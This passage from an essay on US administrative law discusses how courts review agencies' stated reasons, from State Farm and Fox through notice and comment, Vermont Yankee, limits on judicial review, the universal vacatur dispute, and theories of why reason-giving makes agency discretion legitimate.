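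It is less clear that NHTSA relied on a forbidden factor. The Act allowed it to consider cost, though congressional committee reports called safety the overriding consideration. The closest candidate is the industry's preference. In a passage that Bolinder quotes, White wrote that carmakers had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost", and that their choice of a weaker device was no reason to revoke the standard. The fourth ground played no visible part in the ruling. White could hardly have thought the decision beyond explanation, because he left NHTSA free to withdraw the requirement again if it could explain why.

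### The disagreement over detachable belts

All nine Justices agreed that NHTSA had to explain why it had abandoned airbags and continuous belts. They split five to four on whether the explanation it had given about detachable belts was good enough.

The best evidence came from surveys of cars already on the road. In Volkswagen Rabbits, 34% of people used manual belts and 84% used automatic ones. In Chevettes from 1978 and 1979 the figures were 34% and 72%. NHTSA discounted the surveys because interlocks guarded the automatic belts and because the buyers were not typical. White accepted that it was entitled to do so. (A footnote in his opinion reports that General Motors had removed the interlock from Chevettes sold in 1980, where use was still 70% against 31%, but he did not press the point.)

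White objected that NHTSA had ignored inertia. People must fasten a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Surveys found that between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, and that many others forgot or found them a nuisance. So there were grounds to think that automatic belts would turn occasional users into regular ones. White wrote that NHTSA could act despite uncertainty, but could not just recite "substantial uncertainty". It had to discuss the evidence it had and justify withdrawing the requirement without first looking for more.

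Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, found the explanation adequate, though "by no means a model". NHTSA had conceded that belt use would probably rise a little and had judged that the increase would not be worth the cost. The majority could establish that NHTSA had omitted airbags by reading the document. Its point about inertia was also good, but it required the Justices to assess how drivers behave, which is close to doing NHTSA's job.

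Rehnquist also noted that the change of policy seemed related to the election of a President from another party. He called this "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its programmes, so long as it stayed within the limits Congress had set. An election can change how much public annoyance officials will risk to save lives, or how sure they want to be before they spend a billion dollars, though it cannot change how many drivers will detach their seat belts. Rehnquist still wanted the agency to explain its decision on airbags.

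The Court had not ordered the department to bring back the passive-restraint requirement, but the department did so after the remand. In July 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule that phased in passive restraints from the 1987 model year. The rule would lapse if states with two-thirds of the US population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. That did not happen, and in 1991 Congress required airbags. In *Chenery*, by contrast, the SEC reached the same decision again with better reasons. *State Farm* may not have been the only cause of the reversal, since the department also had a new Secretary by then.

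### Changing a policy

White had written that an agency that changes course must supply "a reasoned analysis", beyond what might be required if it had never acted. Lower courts could read this as a stricter test for new policies. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) arose after the FCC began to treat even isolated swear words on television as indecent, having tolerated them for years. Justice Scalia held for the Court that the APA contains no stricter test for a change in policy. As Bolinder summarises the ruling, the agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that they are better than the reasons for the old one. It must give a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

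*Fox* also relaxed the demand for evidence. Scalia wrote that an agency may be acting arbitrarily if it fails to collect data it could readily obtain, but that a court cannot insist on data nobody could obtain, such as a measurement of the harm that swearing on television does to children.

Some agencies still fail to meet these conditions. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Labor Department had reversed, without adequate reasons, its position on overtime pay for certain staff at car dealerships, so the Court gave no weight to the department's reading of the statute. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), companies that wanted to sell flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes complained that the Food and Drug Administration had told them to submit one kind of evidence and then rejected their applications for lacking another. Pierce notes in *The Future of the Duty to Engage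 in Reasoned Decision-Making* that the Court applied the duty to explain a change of position. The Court unanimously found the agency's decisions consistent enough with its earlier guidance, and sent back the separate question of whether the agency's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans had made any difference.

### False reasons and late reasons

In the cases so far, the courts assumed that an agency's stated reason was its real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed the Secretary of Commerce's decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. A majority found the decision "reasonable and reasonably explained". A different majority, with Chief Justice Roberts the only Justice in both, sent it back to the agency because the explanation was a pretext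 (a stated reason that hides the real one). Evidence showed that the Secretary had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The administration then dropped the question.

Bolinder thinks that nothing in the APA supports this result, since an agency may have political motives for a decision that its record otherwise justifies. He quotes Justice Thomas, who objected in a partial dissent that a decision is not arbitrary merely because the official had "other, unstated reasons" for it. On that view, the court need only ask whether the stated reason could support the decision. Thomas also suggested that the ruling might prove "a ticket good for this day and this train only", with no force in later cases.

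But *Chenery* requires a court to judge the grounds on which the agency acted, and that rule would mean little if an agency could satisfy it with a made-up one. Proving pretext is the harder problem, because an agency largely controls its own record. The challengers in the census case relied on internal documents and testimony from outside the record. Courts rarely allow challengers to look for such evidence, so they have few opportunities to find a pretext that an agency has documented carefully.

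A year later, in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court dealt with reasons that came too late. The case concerned a programme that protected people brought to the United States as children from deportation and made them eligible for work permits and other benefits. The department ended the whole programme in 2017, saying it was illegal. As *Responding to Alternatives*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, explains, the department's reasons applied only to the benefits. It had not considered ending those and keeping the protection from deportation. That omission was enough to make the decision arbitrary, as the failure to consider airbags had been in *State Farm*.

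In 2018, after a court asked for a better explanation, a new Secretary of Homeland Security issued a memorandum with further policy reasons. Roberts refused to consider most of them. He wrote that when a court sends a decision back, the agency can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons. The Secretary had left the old decision in place, so her new reasons were post hoc. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed. He thought that the ban on late reasons applies to lawyers defending an agency in court, and that a department head who signs an explanation speaks for the agency itself.

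The difference between the two options matters even though the Secretary could have issued a new order with the same reasons. A new decision would have required her to start from the current facts, including how many people had by then built their lives around the programme. If she could have added reasons to the old decision instead, she could have ignored any current facts that weighed against it.

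### Four rulings since 2021

*Arbitrary and Capricious Review at the Court After FCC v. Prometheus*, a commentary published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, argues that the census and immigration cases looked like a return to hard look review but were probably exceptions. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Court unanimously upheld the FCC's conclusion that three rules limiting who could own newspapers and broadcasters were no longer necessary, even though the agency had little data on how repeal would affect ownership by women and minorities. Kavanaugh wrote for the Court that a court simply ensures that the agency stayed within "a zone of reasonableness", a phrase he had used in his partial dissent in *Regents*.

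This is hard to reconcile with White's view that an agency should justify repealing a rule without first looking for more evidence. But the statute in *Prometheus* required the FCC to review its ownership rules every four years and repeal any that no longer served the public interest, while Standard 208 was not subject to any such presumption in favor of repeal.

*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) went the other way. The EPA had rejected the ozone plans of more than 20 states and imposed a single federal plan. It set the plan's pollution limits by estimating how much spending would still bring worthwhile reductions across all those states. Commenters asked whether the limits would still make sense if some states dropped out, and some did after several courts blocked the EPA's rejections. The Court suspended the plan because the final rule did not answer that question. The EPA pointed out that the rule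 kept the plan in force for the remaining states if others left, but the majority replied that "awareness is not itself an explanation". Justice Barrett, with three others, thought that the EPA's method did not depend on the number of states, so the supposed gap was not an important aspect of the problem. White's second ground leaves room for such disputes because judges have to decide what was important before they can call an omission fatal.

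The strongest recent language in favour of agencies comes from *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), in which Justice Kavanaugh summed up the proper approach to cases under the National Environmental Policy Act in one word, "Deference". *Administrative Law's Neoclassical Turn in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (Bendisz, 2026) describes the case. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of north-eastern Utah. The Act required the Board first to write a "detailed" statement of the environmental effects. The statement ran to more than 3,600 pages with its appendices, but it did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The D.C. Circuit found this inadequate, and the Supreme Court reversed without dissent.

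The ruling came a year after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what statutes mean. Bendisz sees the two rulings as complementary. A court decides for itself what "detailed" means but reviews lightly the agency's choice of which details a particular report needs. He also reports that the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule doubts courts can keep law and policy apart. For example, a judge who reads "detailed" to include the effects of refining also decides what the agency must study.

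It is unclear how much *Seven County* changes outside environmental statements. The statute in that case required only a report, and the Court stressed that the statute was purely procedural. Three Justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no authority to act on the effects of drilling and refining.

### Whether *State Farm* should survive

In January 2026, the online publication *The Regulatory Review* ran a debate about whether the Supreme Court should abandon the doctrine. Pierce, who teaches administrative law at George Washington University, wants to keep it, even though he thinks the text of the APA is against him. Eric Claeys of George Mason University agrees with him about the text but suggests overruling *State Farm* entirely in *Some Doubts About the Duty of Reasoned Decision-Making*.

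Both base their textual argument on what "arbitrary" and "capricious" meant to lawyers in 1946. They rely on *Pacific States Box & Basket Co. v. White*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court presumed that the facts needed to justify a rule existed unless the challenger proved otherwise. The agency did not have to make findings or explain itself, and its lawyers could suggest a justification in court. NHTSA would probably have won under that test, because its lawyers had plausible objections to airbags. Pierce adds that Kavanaugh, as an appeals judge, criticised a related duty to disclose technical data as having no basis in the APA's text, and could now apply the same reasoning to *State Farm*.

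One reply is that *Pacific States* was a constitutional challenge to an Oregon rule about berry containers, and Congress may have meant federal agencies to face more than the minimum that the Constitution demands of a state. White rejected that equation in a footnote in *State Farm*, because the presumption courts make in favour of Congress's statutes differs from the one they make for agencies. *Pacific States* was also not the last relevant decision before the APA. Bolinder describes a 1936 case about telephone companies' accounts in which Justice Cardozo asked only whether the agency had acted on a "whim", but still considered the companies' objections and compared the agency's choices with the purposes of the statute. In 1943, three years before Congress passed the APA, *Chenery* barred courts from supplying an agency's reasons. The APA also requires courts to review the "whole record",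 which would be odd if imaginary facts were enough.

The replies are not conclusive. *Chenery* concerned an order in an individual case, while *Pacific States* concerned a general rule, for which judges may have expected less explanation. The replies also give good grounds for *State Farm*'s requirements that an agency state its own reasons and that something in the record support them, but much weaker grounds for the view of five Justices that NHTSA's explanation of detachable belts was inadequate.

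Bolinder, writing separately, takes roughly this position. He would keep White's four grounds but apply them lightly, and he describes *State Farm* as "right test; wrong result" on the seat belts. An agency would lose if it had acted irrationally, maliciously or without explanation, but a weak explanation would usually pass. He cites Gersen and Vermeule, who counted 64 such challenges that the Supreme Court decided on the merits between 1982 and 2016. Agencies lost 13% of them, or 8% excluding the cases they also lost on statutory grounds. If he is right that review is already this gentle, a softer test would change little in the Supreme Court. However, the figures cover only cases the Court chose to hear, and agencies may write better explanations when they expect a hard look.

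Pierce's practical argument is that a duty to support every major change with reasons and evidence would slow the swings in policy from one President to the next. He believes that Congress can no longer pass compromise legislation, so each President tries to reverse the last one's policies by other means. Without the duty, he expects these swings to do terrible damage to society and the economy. He would apply the duty to the President too, although the APA does not cover Presidents and he concedes that no other statute imposes it on them. By one count he cites, 137 statutes give Presidents powers they can use directly.

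Claeys answers that elections are supposed to change policy. He thinks that when Congress leaves a broad gap because its members cannot agree, successive Presidents should be free to try different ways of filling it. He also fears that judges mistake policies they dislike for arbitrary ones. Bolinder shares that fear and cites a 2007 study by Miles and Sunstein, which found that Democratic appointees were far more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and that the reverse was true of Republican appointees.

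Claeys's main example is President Trump's order halting new approvals for wind-energy projects. In December 2025 a federal district court set it aside because the departments carrying it out had no justification except that the President had told them to. Claeys thinks this prevented the government from doing what its voters wanted. Rehnquist's partial dissent, which he quotes with approval, may not go that far. Rehnquist let an election influence how officials weigh costs and benefits, but he expected them to do the weighing and to say so. Departments that cited some evidence that the costs of wind farms exceed their benefits would have a good case under his approach and a fair one under the majority's. *Chenery* also suggests that Pierce expects too much of the duty to give reasons, since an agency determined to change course can often come back with better ones. The Regulatory Review's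 overview of the series, *The Uncertain Future of Hard Look Review*, lists two other defenders of reasoned decision-making. One of them, Robert Glicksman, urged courts to distinguish more carefully between an agency's procedural duties and the substance of its choice.

### European and English law

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. This duty covers legislation as well as individual decisions, so EU lawmakers must give reasons, unlike the US Congress. The Court of Justice of the European Union asks whether the statement shows the institution's reasoning clearly enough for those affected to understand it and for judges to review it. A short account usually suffices for a general measure. The court treats a missing explanation as a separate defect from a wrong one, and an institution normally cannot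 cure the omission by explaining itself for the first time in court.

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons for decisions, though many statutes require them. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed the common law rule but held that fairness can require reasons in particular circumstances. It required the Home Secretary to tell prisoners serving mandatory life sentences why he had departed from the minimum term that the judges had recommended. Courts can strike down an irrational decision whether or not it came with reasons. If all the known facts favour a different decision and the minister gives no reasons, the court may infer that he had no good reason. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a case about a homeless family, the Court of Appeal said that an authority with a statutory duty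 to give reasons may use later evidence to clarify them, but generally not to replace them.

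## Notice and comment, and the limits of court review

An agency that only has to give reasons can choose which problems to discuss. Notice and comment limits that freedom, because outsiders can raise other problems before a rule is final. The APA describes the procedure in a few sentences, but court decisions in the 1970s made it much more demanding.

### The Act's text and the courts' additions

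Section 553 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code requires fairly little of agencies. An agency may publish "a description of the subjects and issues involved" instead of a draft of its rule. Since 2023 it must also link to a plain-language summary of up to 100 words. The section sets no minimum period for comments and lets the agency decide whether to hear anyone in person. The agency must consider the relevant comments before it writes its statement of basis and purpose, and it must normally publish the final rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

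Federal appeals courts read further duties into this text. An agency must disclose the data behind its proposal, answer significant comments, and adopt a final rule that people could have foreseen from the proposal.

Lawyers usually trace the disclosure duty to the D.C. Circuit's *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), written by Judge Leventhal, who had ruled on the wage freeze two years earlier. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base its limits for new plants on pollution controls that it found "adequately demonstrated". In December 1971 the EPA limited dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material. It relied partly on tests at a Pennsylvania plant but released only a summary of them. Manufacturers did not learn how the EPA's contractor had done the tests until four months after the EPA adopted the rule.

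One manufacturer then gave the details to an engineer, Ralph Striker, who thought the sampling was badly wrong. He put emissions in one test at about 0.404 pounds per ton, while the EPA had reported 0.202. If he was right, a kiln the EPA had used to show that the limit was achievable had exceeded it by about a third. The court sent the matter back so that the EPA could consider his analysis, but the EPA merely added it to the file. Leventhal objected to the late disclosure and to the EPA's failure to respond to Striker, and sent the matter back again so that the EPA would answer him.

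He did not expect the EPA to answer every comment. A comment had to show why an alleged mistake might have affected the result, and manufacturers could normally raise in court only the points they had already made to the agency.

### Smoked whitefish

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (1977) concerned a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule against botulism. From 1970 the FDA required processors to heat smoked fish to 180°F for 30 minutes, or to 150°F if the fish contained more salt. A company that smoked whitefish had commented that such heat would destroy some types of fish. The federal Bureau of Commercial Fisheries had suggested lower temperatures combined with salt and the preservative nitrite, a method the FDA already accepted for another fish, chub. The FDA answered neither point, and it never told the industry which studies it relied on. All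 eight recorded botulism cases from smoked whitefish had involved vacuum packs, which the industry had since abandoned.

The court held the rule invalid for whitefish that was not vacuum-packed. It reasoned that hiding the data was much like refusing comments, because people cannot criticise a study they have not read. It also thought the "concise general statement" would be a poor safeguard if an agency could leave vital questions out of it. Judge Gurfein wrote that agencies do not have "quite the prerogative of obscurantism reserved to legislatures". The FDA might have been entitled to put public health ahead of the whitefish trade, but it had to say whether it was doing so or thought the trade could comply.

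The FDA's mandate was also loose. The statute covered food prepared under "insanitary conditions", and it was doubtful whether this included bacteria already in the fish when it reached a clean factory. The court decided that it did, for the sake of public health, and then gave this broad reading as a reason to be stricter about procedure. So the court treated procedure as partial compensation for a vague grant of power. *Whitman* does not rule this out, since the Second Circuit was interpreting the statute and nobody had argued that the statute was unconstitutional.

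### Changes between the proposal and the final rule

Agencies sometimes change a proposal because of a comment. The FDA's 150°F option, for example, came from a trade association's comment. If an agency had to invite new comments after every change, it would have a reason to ignore the ones it already had. The First Circuit therefore held in 1979, in a case about EPA pollution limits, that a proposal does not guarantee companies that the agency will make only the changes they suggested.

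The final rule must still be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. *Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985) concerned a Department of Agriculture food programme for mothers and young children. The department's proposal kept flavoured milk on the list of approved foods, but the final rule removed it. An appeals court found the notice inadequate because chocolate makers had had no reason to defend a product that the department was proposing to keep.

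### *Vermont Yankee*

Some judges wanted more than written comments. *Procedures in Addition to Notice and the Opportunity for Comment* (1976) cites a 1973 D.C. Circuit decision that called for the "testing and illumination" of evidence associated with courtroom-style hearings. The Supreme Court stopped this in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). The Atomic Energy Commission had adopted a rule on how to count the environmental effects of nuclear fuel and its waste when licensing reactors. The Commission had held a hearing, which section 553 did not require, but had not let opponents cross-examine its experts. The D.C. Circuit set aside the part of the rule on waste because it thought these procedures were inadequate.

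Justice Rehnquist, writing for a unanimous Court, held that section 553 generally sets the most procedure that courts may demand in rulemaking, though agencies may choose to offer more. He feared that if judges decided afterwards which procedures would have been best, agencies would protect themselves by holding something like a trial for every rule. But the Court sent the case back to the D.C. Circuit to consider whether the record supported the rule.

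That kind of review helps explain why the duties to disclose data and answer comments survived. When a court finds a rule arbitrary because the agency ignored a serious objection, it is applying section 706, not adding a step to section 553 as it would by ordering cross-examination. Agencies soon learn from such rulings to answer serious objections. *Nova Scotia* had already tied both duties to the Act's language on comments, the statement of basis and purpose, and review of the "whole record". *State Farm* then strengthened the connection by requiring agencies to examine the relevant data.

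The argument works better for answering comments than for disclosing data. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that agencies must respond to significant comments. But an agency could have solid evidence for a rule and show it to no one until the rule was final, and section 553 does not mention evidence. According to Pierce, Kavanaugh objected to the disclosure duty partly because he thought it conflicted with *Vermont Yankee*. Congress wrote a similar duty into the Clean Air Act in 1977, which could mean it approved of Leventhal's ruling or thought the APA alone did not require disclosure.

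The Supreme Court has rejected other procedural requirements that lower courts added. In *Perez*, it overturned a D.C. Circuit rule that agencies must use notice and comment to change a settled interpretation of their own regulations. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), it refused to ask whether officials had kept an open mind about the comments they received, so an agency that has largely made up its mind can still comply with section 553.

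### What comments add to reasons

Striker's figures and the whitefish company's warning show what comments can add to a duty to give reasons. The EPA could have described its tests and declared the limit achievable, and a judge would probably have seen nothing wrong with that explanation, because questioning the numbers required knowing how to sample kiln dust.

Comments also put objections on record before the agency writes its final explanation. The agency then has to address them, and its lawyers cannot easily claim later that nobody had noticed the problem. Challengers, for their part, usually cannot raise an objection for the first time in court. The procedure suits a trade association that can hire an engineer better than it suits people who never heard about the proposal, or who knew it would hurt them but could not explain why in technical terms. And an agency can answer an objection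 without changing its rule, so we cannot infer from the procedure alone how often comments make a difference.

### Rules that skip the procedure

Section 553 exempts from notice and comment both interpretive rules, which explain what an agency thinks existing law means, and general statements of policy, which announce how it plans to use its discretion. In principle, neither creates new legal duties. Before its 1970 rule, for instance, the FDA had issued similar but nonbinding guidelines on smoking fish. But a company that depends on an agency's approval may follow its guidance anyway, and the guidance then works much like a rule the public had no chance to comment on.

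Some agencies use notice and comment even where they are exempt. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) has encouraged this and has urged Congress to narrow several exemptions. Agencies can also stop using the procedure voluntarily. In 1971 the department that is now Health and Human Services promised to use it for rules on grants and benefits, but the department withdrew that promise in early 2025.

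An agency may also skip notice and comment for "good cause" if it finds the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In April 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, which told agencies to check their rules against ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Ohio v. EPA*. It told them to repeal plainly unlawful rules without notice and comment wherever the good-cause exception allowed. It argued that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary if a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal.

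That argument is convincing if the Court has already struck down a nearly identical rule. More often, people disagree about whether a decision on one statute makes a rule under another statute unlawful, and comments would help the agency answer that question. The agency has to give its reasons for relying on good cause, so a challenger can at least ask a court to check them.

### Decisions that courts will not review

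The exemptions in section 553 remove the comment period but usually leave court review in place. Other provisions remove court review, including the APA's exclusion of decisions "committed to agency discretion by law". Courts take this phrase to cover mainly decisions for which the statute gives them no standard to apply and decisions not to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to review the FDA's decision not to act against states that executed prisoners with drugs it had not approved for that use.

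Courts apply this exclusion narrowly, but it is a problem for the idea that reasons can replace a precise mandate, because a court cannot examine the reasons at all if the mandate is vague enough.

Congress can also bar review of decisions that do have a standard. Before 1990, the executive let people from some dangerous countries stay in the United States under a programme without statutory criteria. When a union challenged a refusal to extend it, one D.C. Circuit judge found "no meaningful standard" for judging the decision. Congress then created Temporary Protected Status, which lets people from designated countries work and protects them from deportation. The statute lists the conditions for designating a country and requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult other agencies, review each designation at least every 18 months, and publish a notice before ending one. But it allows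 "no judicial review of any determination" about a designation.

In the Supreme Court's *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), Syrians and Haitians challenged the Secretary's decisions to end their countries' designations. They argued that Congress had barred review of her conclusions but not of how she reached them. On Syria, she had consulted the State Department in a terse email and received an equally brief answer. Justice Alito, writing for six Justices on this point, held that the bar covered the procedure too. He reasoned that "determination" can mean the process of deciding as well as the result, and that each step in the process was itself a decision. The challengers warned that a Secretary could then end a designation by flipping a coin. Alito replied that Congress would have ways to stop such abuses, including its control of funding.

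Justice Kagan dissented, joined by two others. According to the Federalist Society's summary, she thought the bar covered only the final judgment about conditions in a country, so courts could still enforce the separate steps Congress required. Under the majority's reading, the Secretary has a more precise mandate and more procedural duties than officials had before 1990, but people who lose their protection cannot enforce either in court. The Court did not decide whether the bar extends to constitutional claims, but it found the Haitians' claim of racial discrimination unlikely to succeed.

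The ruling may matter outside immigration. Government lawyers cited it in a *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) filed in a lawsuit by the drug company AstraZeneca. Its effect elsewhere will depend on how Congress worded each bar on court review. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* (2026) advises businesses to find out whether a court can review a decision before preparing arguments about the agency's record.

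In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the APA, because the Act does not mention him and the Court would not subject him to it without a clear statement from Congress. He therefore does not have to invite comments or pass the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Pierce notes that the second Trump administration has taken most of its major initiatives through direct presidential action.

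Courts can still decide whether the President had the power he used, as they did with the tariffs in *Learning Resources*. Agencies that carry out his orders also remain subject to the APA, so the challengers to the wind-energy order could win. The gap is widest where a statute gives the President personally a power he can use without an agency's help.

### What a court can do about an unlawful rule

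Section 706 tells a court to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that fails review, and section 705 lets it postpone a rule while a case is pending. The usual remedy is vacatur, which cancels the rule for everyone, including people who did not sue. In *Portland Cement*, Leventhal sent the rule back to the agency without suspending it. Courts now call this remand without vacatur, and they tend to use it when the agency can probably fix its mistake and cancelling the rule would be disruptive.

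The federal government now disputes that courts have this power. It argues that to "set aside" a rule means only to disregard it in the case at hand, much as a court refuses to apply an unconstitutional statute but leaves it on the books. The Biden administration made the same argument in *United States v. Texas*, as Law & Crime's *'Wow': Chief Justice Roberts, Justice Kavanaugh, and Justice Jackson Audibly Surprised* reported. Chief Justice Roberts called it "fairly radical" at the 2022 hearing. He joked that judges on the D.C. Circuit, where he used to sit, would vacate rules "five times before breakfast", according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *Universal Vacatur Returns To The Supreme Court. Why Regulated Businesses Should Care* (2026). Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Barrett, was more sympathetic to the government.

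In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Court sharply limited injunctions that protect people who are not parties to a lawsuit. It expressly left vacatur under the APA undecided, and lower courts have continued to grant broad relief under that Act. Some challengers have turned to class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. CBS News' *1 year after Supreme Court limited use of nationwide injunctions* (2026) describes how challengers used a class action to block the President's order restricting birthright citizenship.

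The government raised the question again in *Department of Health and Human Services v. Texas Medical Association*. Doctors, a hospital and air-ambulance companies had challenged rules on a figure that arbitrators use to settle disputes over medical bills. An appeals court found parts of the rules unlawful and cancelled them nationwide. The government accepts that those parts were unlawful and contests only the remedy.

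The case shows why relief for the plaintiffs alone can be hard to arrange. Insurers calculate the disputed figure, so a court would have to decide how they should treat the doctors who sued and those who did not. Kavanaugh, who defends vacatur, has made a broader version of this point about people whom a rule harms but does not regulate. Limiting relief to the plaintiffs would also fit poorly with notice and comment, because an agency that had ignored a serious public objection could keep applying its rule to most of the public. But vacatur lets a single district judge cancel a national policy. The government's fallback argument is that vacatur should be discretionary, so that plaintiffs would have to justify it each time.

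The government filed its petition in mid-October 2026. The other side has until 14 December to respond, and the Justices will probably consider early in 2027 whether to take the case, according to the International Business Times UK's *Trump Asks Supreme Court To 'Return the Lower Courts to Their Proper Role'* (2026).

A related case may come first. On 29 September 2026 the Supreme Court suspended a judgment that had set aside guidance on deporting people to countries not named in their immigration proceedings. RedState's *SCOTUS Hands Trump Admin Major Win, Fast-Tracks Third-Country Deportation Fight* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that the Court will hear argument in its December session. One issue is whether the lower court used vacatur to avoid a statute that restricts classwide injunctions in immigration cases. The Justices could decide that issue under immigration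 law alone and leave the general dispute about vacatur open.

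## Arguments that stated reasons make discretion legitimate

Someone who loses a licence or a benefit may sue, get better reasons from the agency, and still ask what right unelected officials had to decide. In US law, discussion of that question usually starts with Richard Stewart's article *The Reformation of American Administrative Law* (1975). Stewart described an older theory that treated an agency as "a mere transmission belt for implementing legislative directives", and explained why that theory no longer worked. Scholars have since proposed several replacements that give stated reasons a larger role.

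### The transmission belt

The older theory assumes that people consent to coercion only by the legislature they elect, so an agency may act against someone only as the legislature has directed. If the directives are clear, and hearings and court review hold the agency to them, the agency makes no choices of its own. *Presidential Administration and the Traditions of Administrative Law* traces the same chain of authority from the people, who ratified the Constitution, to Congress and then to the agencies Congress creates.

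The theory fails when the directives are unclear. *Administrative Law in the Twenty-First Century* (Stewart, 2003) recounts how Congress created many new agencies under open-ended statutes in the 1930s. Courts could still keep an agency within its statute, but the statute allowed almost anything. Suppose two qualified companies want the same radio frequency, and the law tells the agency to license broadcasters as the "public interest" requires. A court can confirm that the agency had the power to choose between them. But Congress did not make that choice, so citing Congress's authority does not explain why one company lost.

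In 1938 James Landis, a New Deal official, offered expertise as a substitute for precise mandates. On this view an agency is like a doctor, whose patients agree that the goal is health and leave the means to someone who knows more. The agency's discretion is then "more apparent than real", a phrase of Stewart's quoted in Bressman's *Beyond Accountability*. The argument requires an agreed goal, but the wartime Price Administrator had seven purposes by Justice Roberts's count, and economics could not determine how much production he should give up for lower prices.

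From the late 1960s, courts tried to make rulemaking more like politics. They let consumer and environmental groups take part and sue, and they required agencies to respond to what participants said. A decision would then be legitimate for much the same reason as a statute, because the affected interests had been represented. Stewart pointed out that these groups appoint themselves as representatives, and that a compromise among them may not serve the public or even be lawful.

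### Reasons owed to the people governed

Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, begins by criticizing how courts justify the duty to give reasons. American and European judges mostly say that reasons help people decide whether to sue and help courts review what officials did. This justification does not give anyone a right to reasons for their own sake. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), for example, the Supreme Court decided which procedures due process requires by weighing the private interest at stake, the procedure's likely contribution to accuracy, and the cost to the government. A statement of reasons would be hard to justify under that test if it did not make decisions more accurate.

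Mashaw thinks people are owed reasons even when the reasons are of no further use to them. Following the philosopher John Gardner, he holds that rational beings need reasons for what they do. Officials who coerce a person without giving reasons treat her as an object, even though she can judge what they are doing. Because democracy rests on the value of each individual, Mashaw concludes that a citizen can accept a law she dislikes only if she can see it as "a plausible instance of rational collective action". Officials have to give her the means to see it that way.

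This would extend the duty well beyond the cases courts now hear. People who would benefit if an agency enforced the law against somebody else usually have no right to a hearing or court review, and so no right to an explanation, but Mashaw would give them a right to one. He cites Justice Marshall, who argued in a 1972 dissent that the government should have to give a reason for turning down any applicant for a public job. Marshall answered the complaint that this would be a burden by saying that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist". Mashaw accepts that judges cannot enforce such a broad right everywhere, and suggests ombudsmen, inspectors general and internal codes of conduct where they cannot. On his view, the government owed the Syrians in *Mullin v. Doe* a proper explanation of why their protection ended, even though no court could order one.

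The argument also seems to require officials to give their real reasons. Gardner warns that people who tailor their reasons to each audience stop making sense even to themselves. A citizen who receives a pretext is judging reasons the official did not act on. On Mashaw's grounds, it would be hard to defend Justice Thomas's position in the census case that an official's unstated motives do not matter if the stated reason is good enough.

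### Reasons that bind the next decision

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If an agency refuses a licence because the applicant lied about its finances, it implies that lying about finances counts against any applicant. If a company the agency favours later tells the same lie, its competitors can cite the earlier decision. The agency can still grant the licence, but it has to find a relevant difference between the companies or admit that its earlier reason was wrong or incomplete.

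Each reason therefore takes away a little of the agency's freedom. Judge Leventhal similarly wrote that the President's power over wages would narrow as the President used it, and Davis wanted agencies to speed up this narrowing by publishing their own standards. Schauer also warned that a reason covers cases the decision-maker has not yet seen, and may commit her to results she would reject if she had seen them. He thought it can therefore be sensible to give no reason, as juries do.

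An agency can avoid binding itself in later cases by phrasing its reasons narrowly. A reason such as "This applicant's conduct, in all the circumstances, made it unsuitable" commits the agency to almost nothing. Under *Fox*, an agency may also abandon a policy openly if it has good reasons for the new one. The protection that stated reasons provide therefore depends on how general they are and on whether anyone compares one decision with the next. Even then, it secures only consistency, which doesn't stop an agency from applying a bad principle in every case.

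Bressman, who also co-wrote the survey of congressional drafters, thinks this kind of protection deserves more credit. She argues that scholars have come to treat political accountability as all an agency needs to be legitimate. She traces this view to the 1960s, when the constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel called court review of legislation "deviant" because it overrides elected majorities. In administrative law, the view led to what she calls the presidential control model, under which agencies are legitimate because an elected President directs them.

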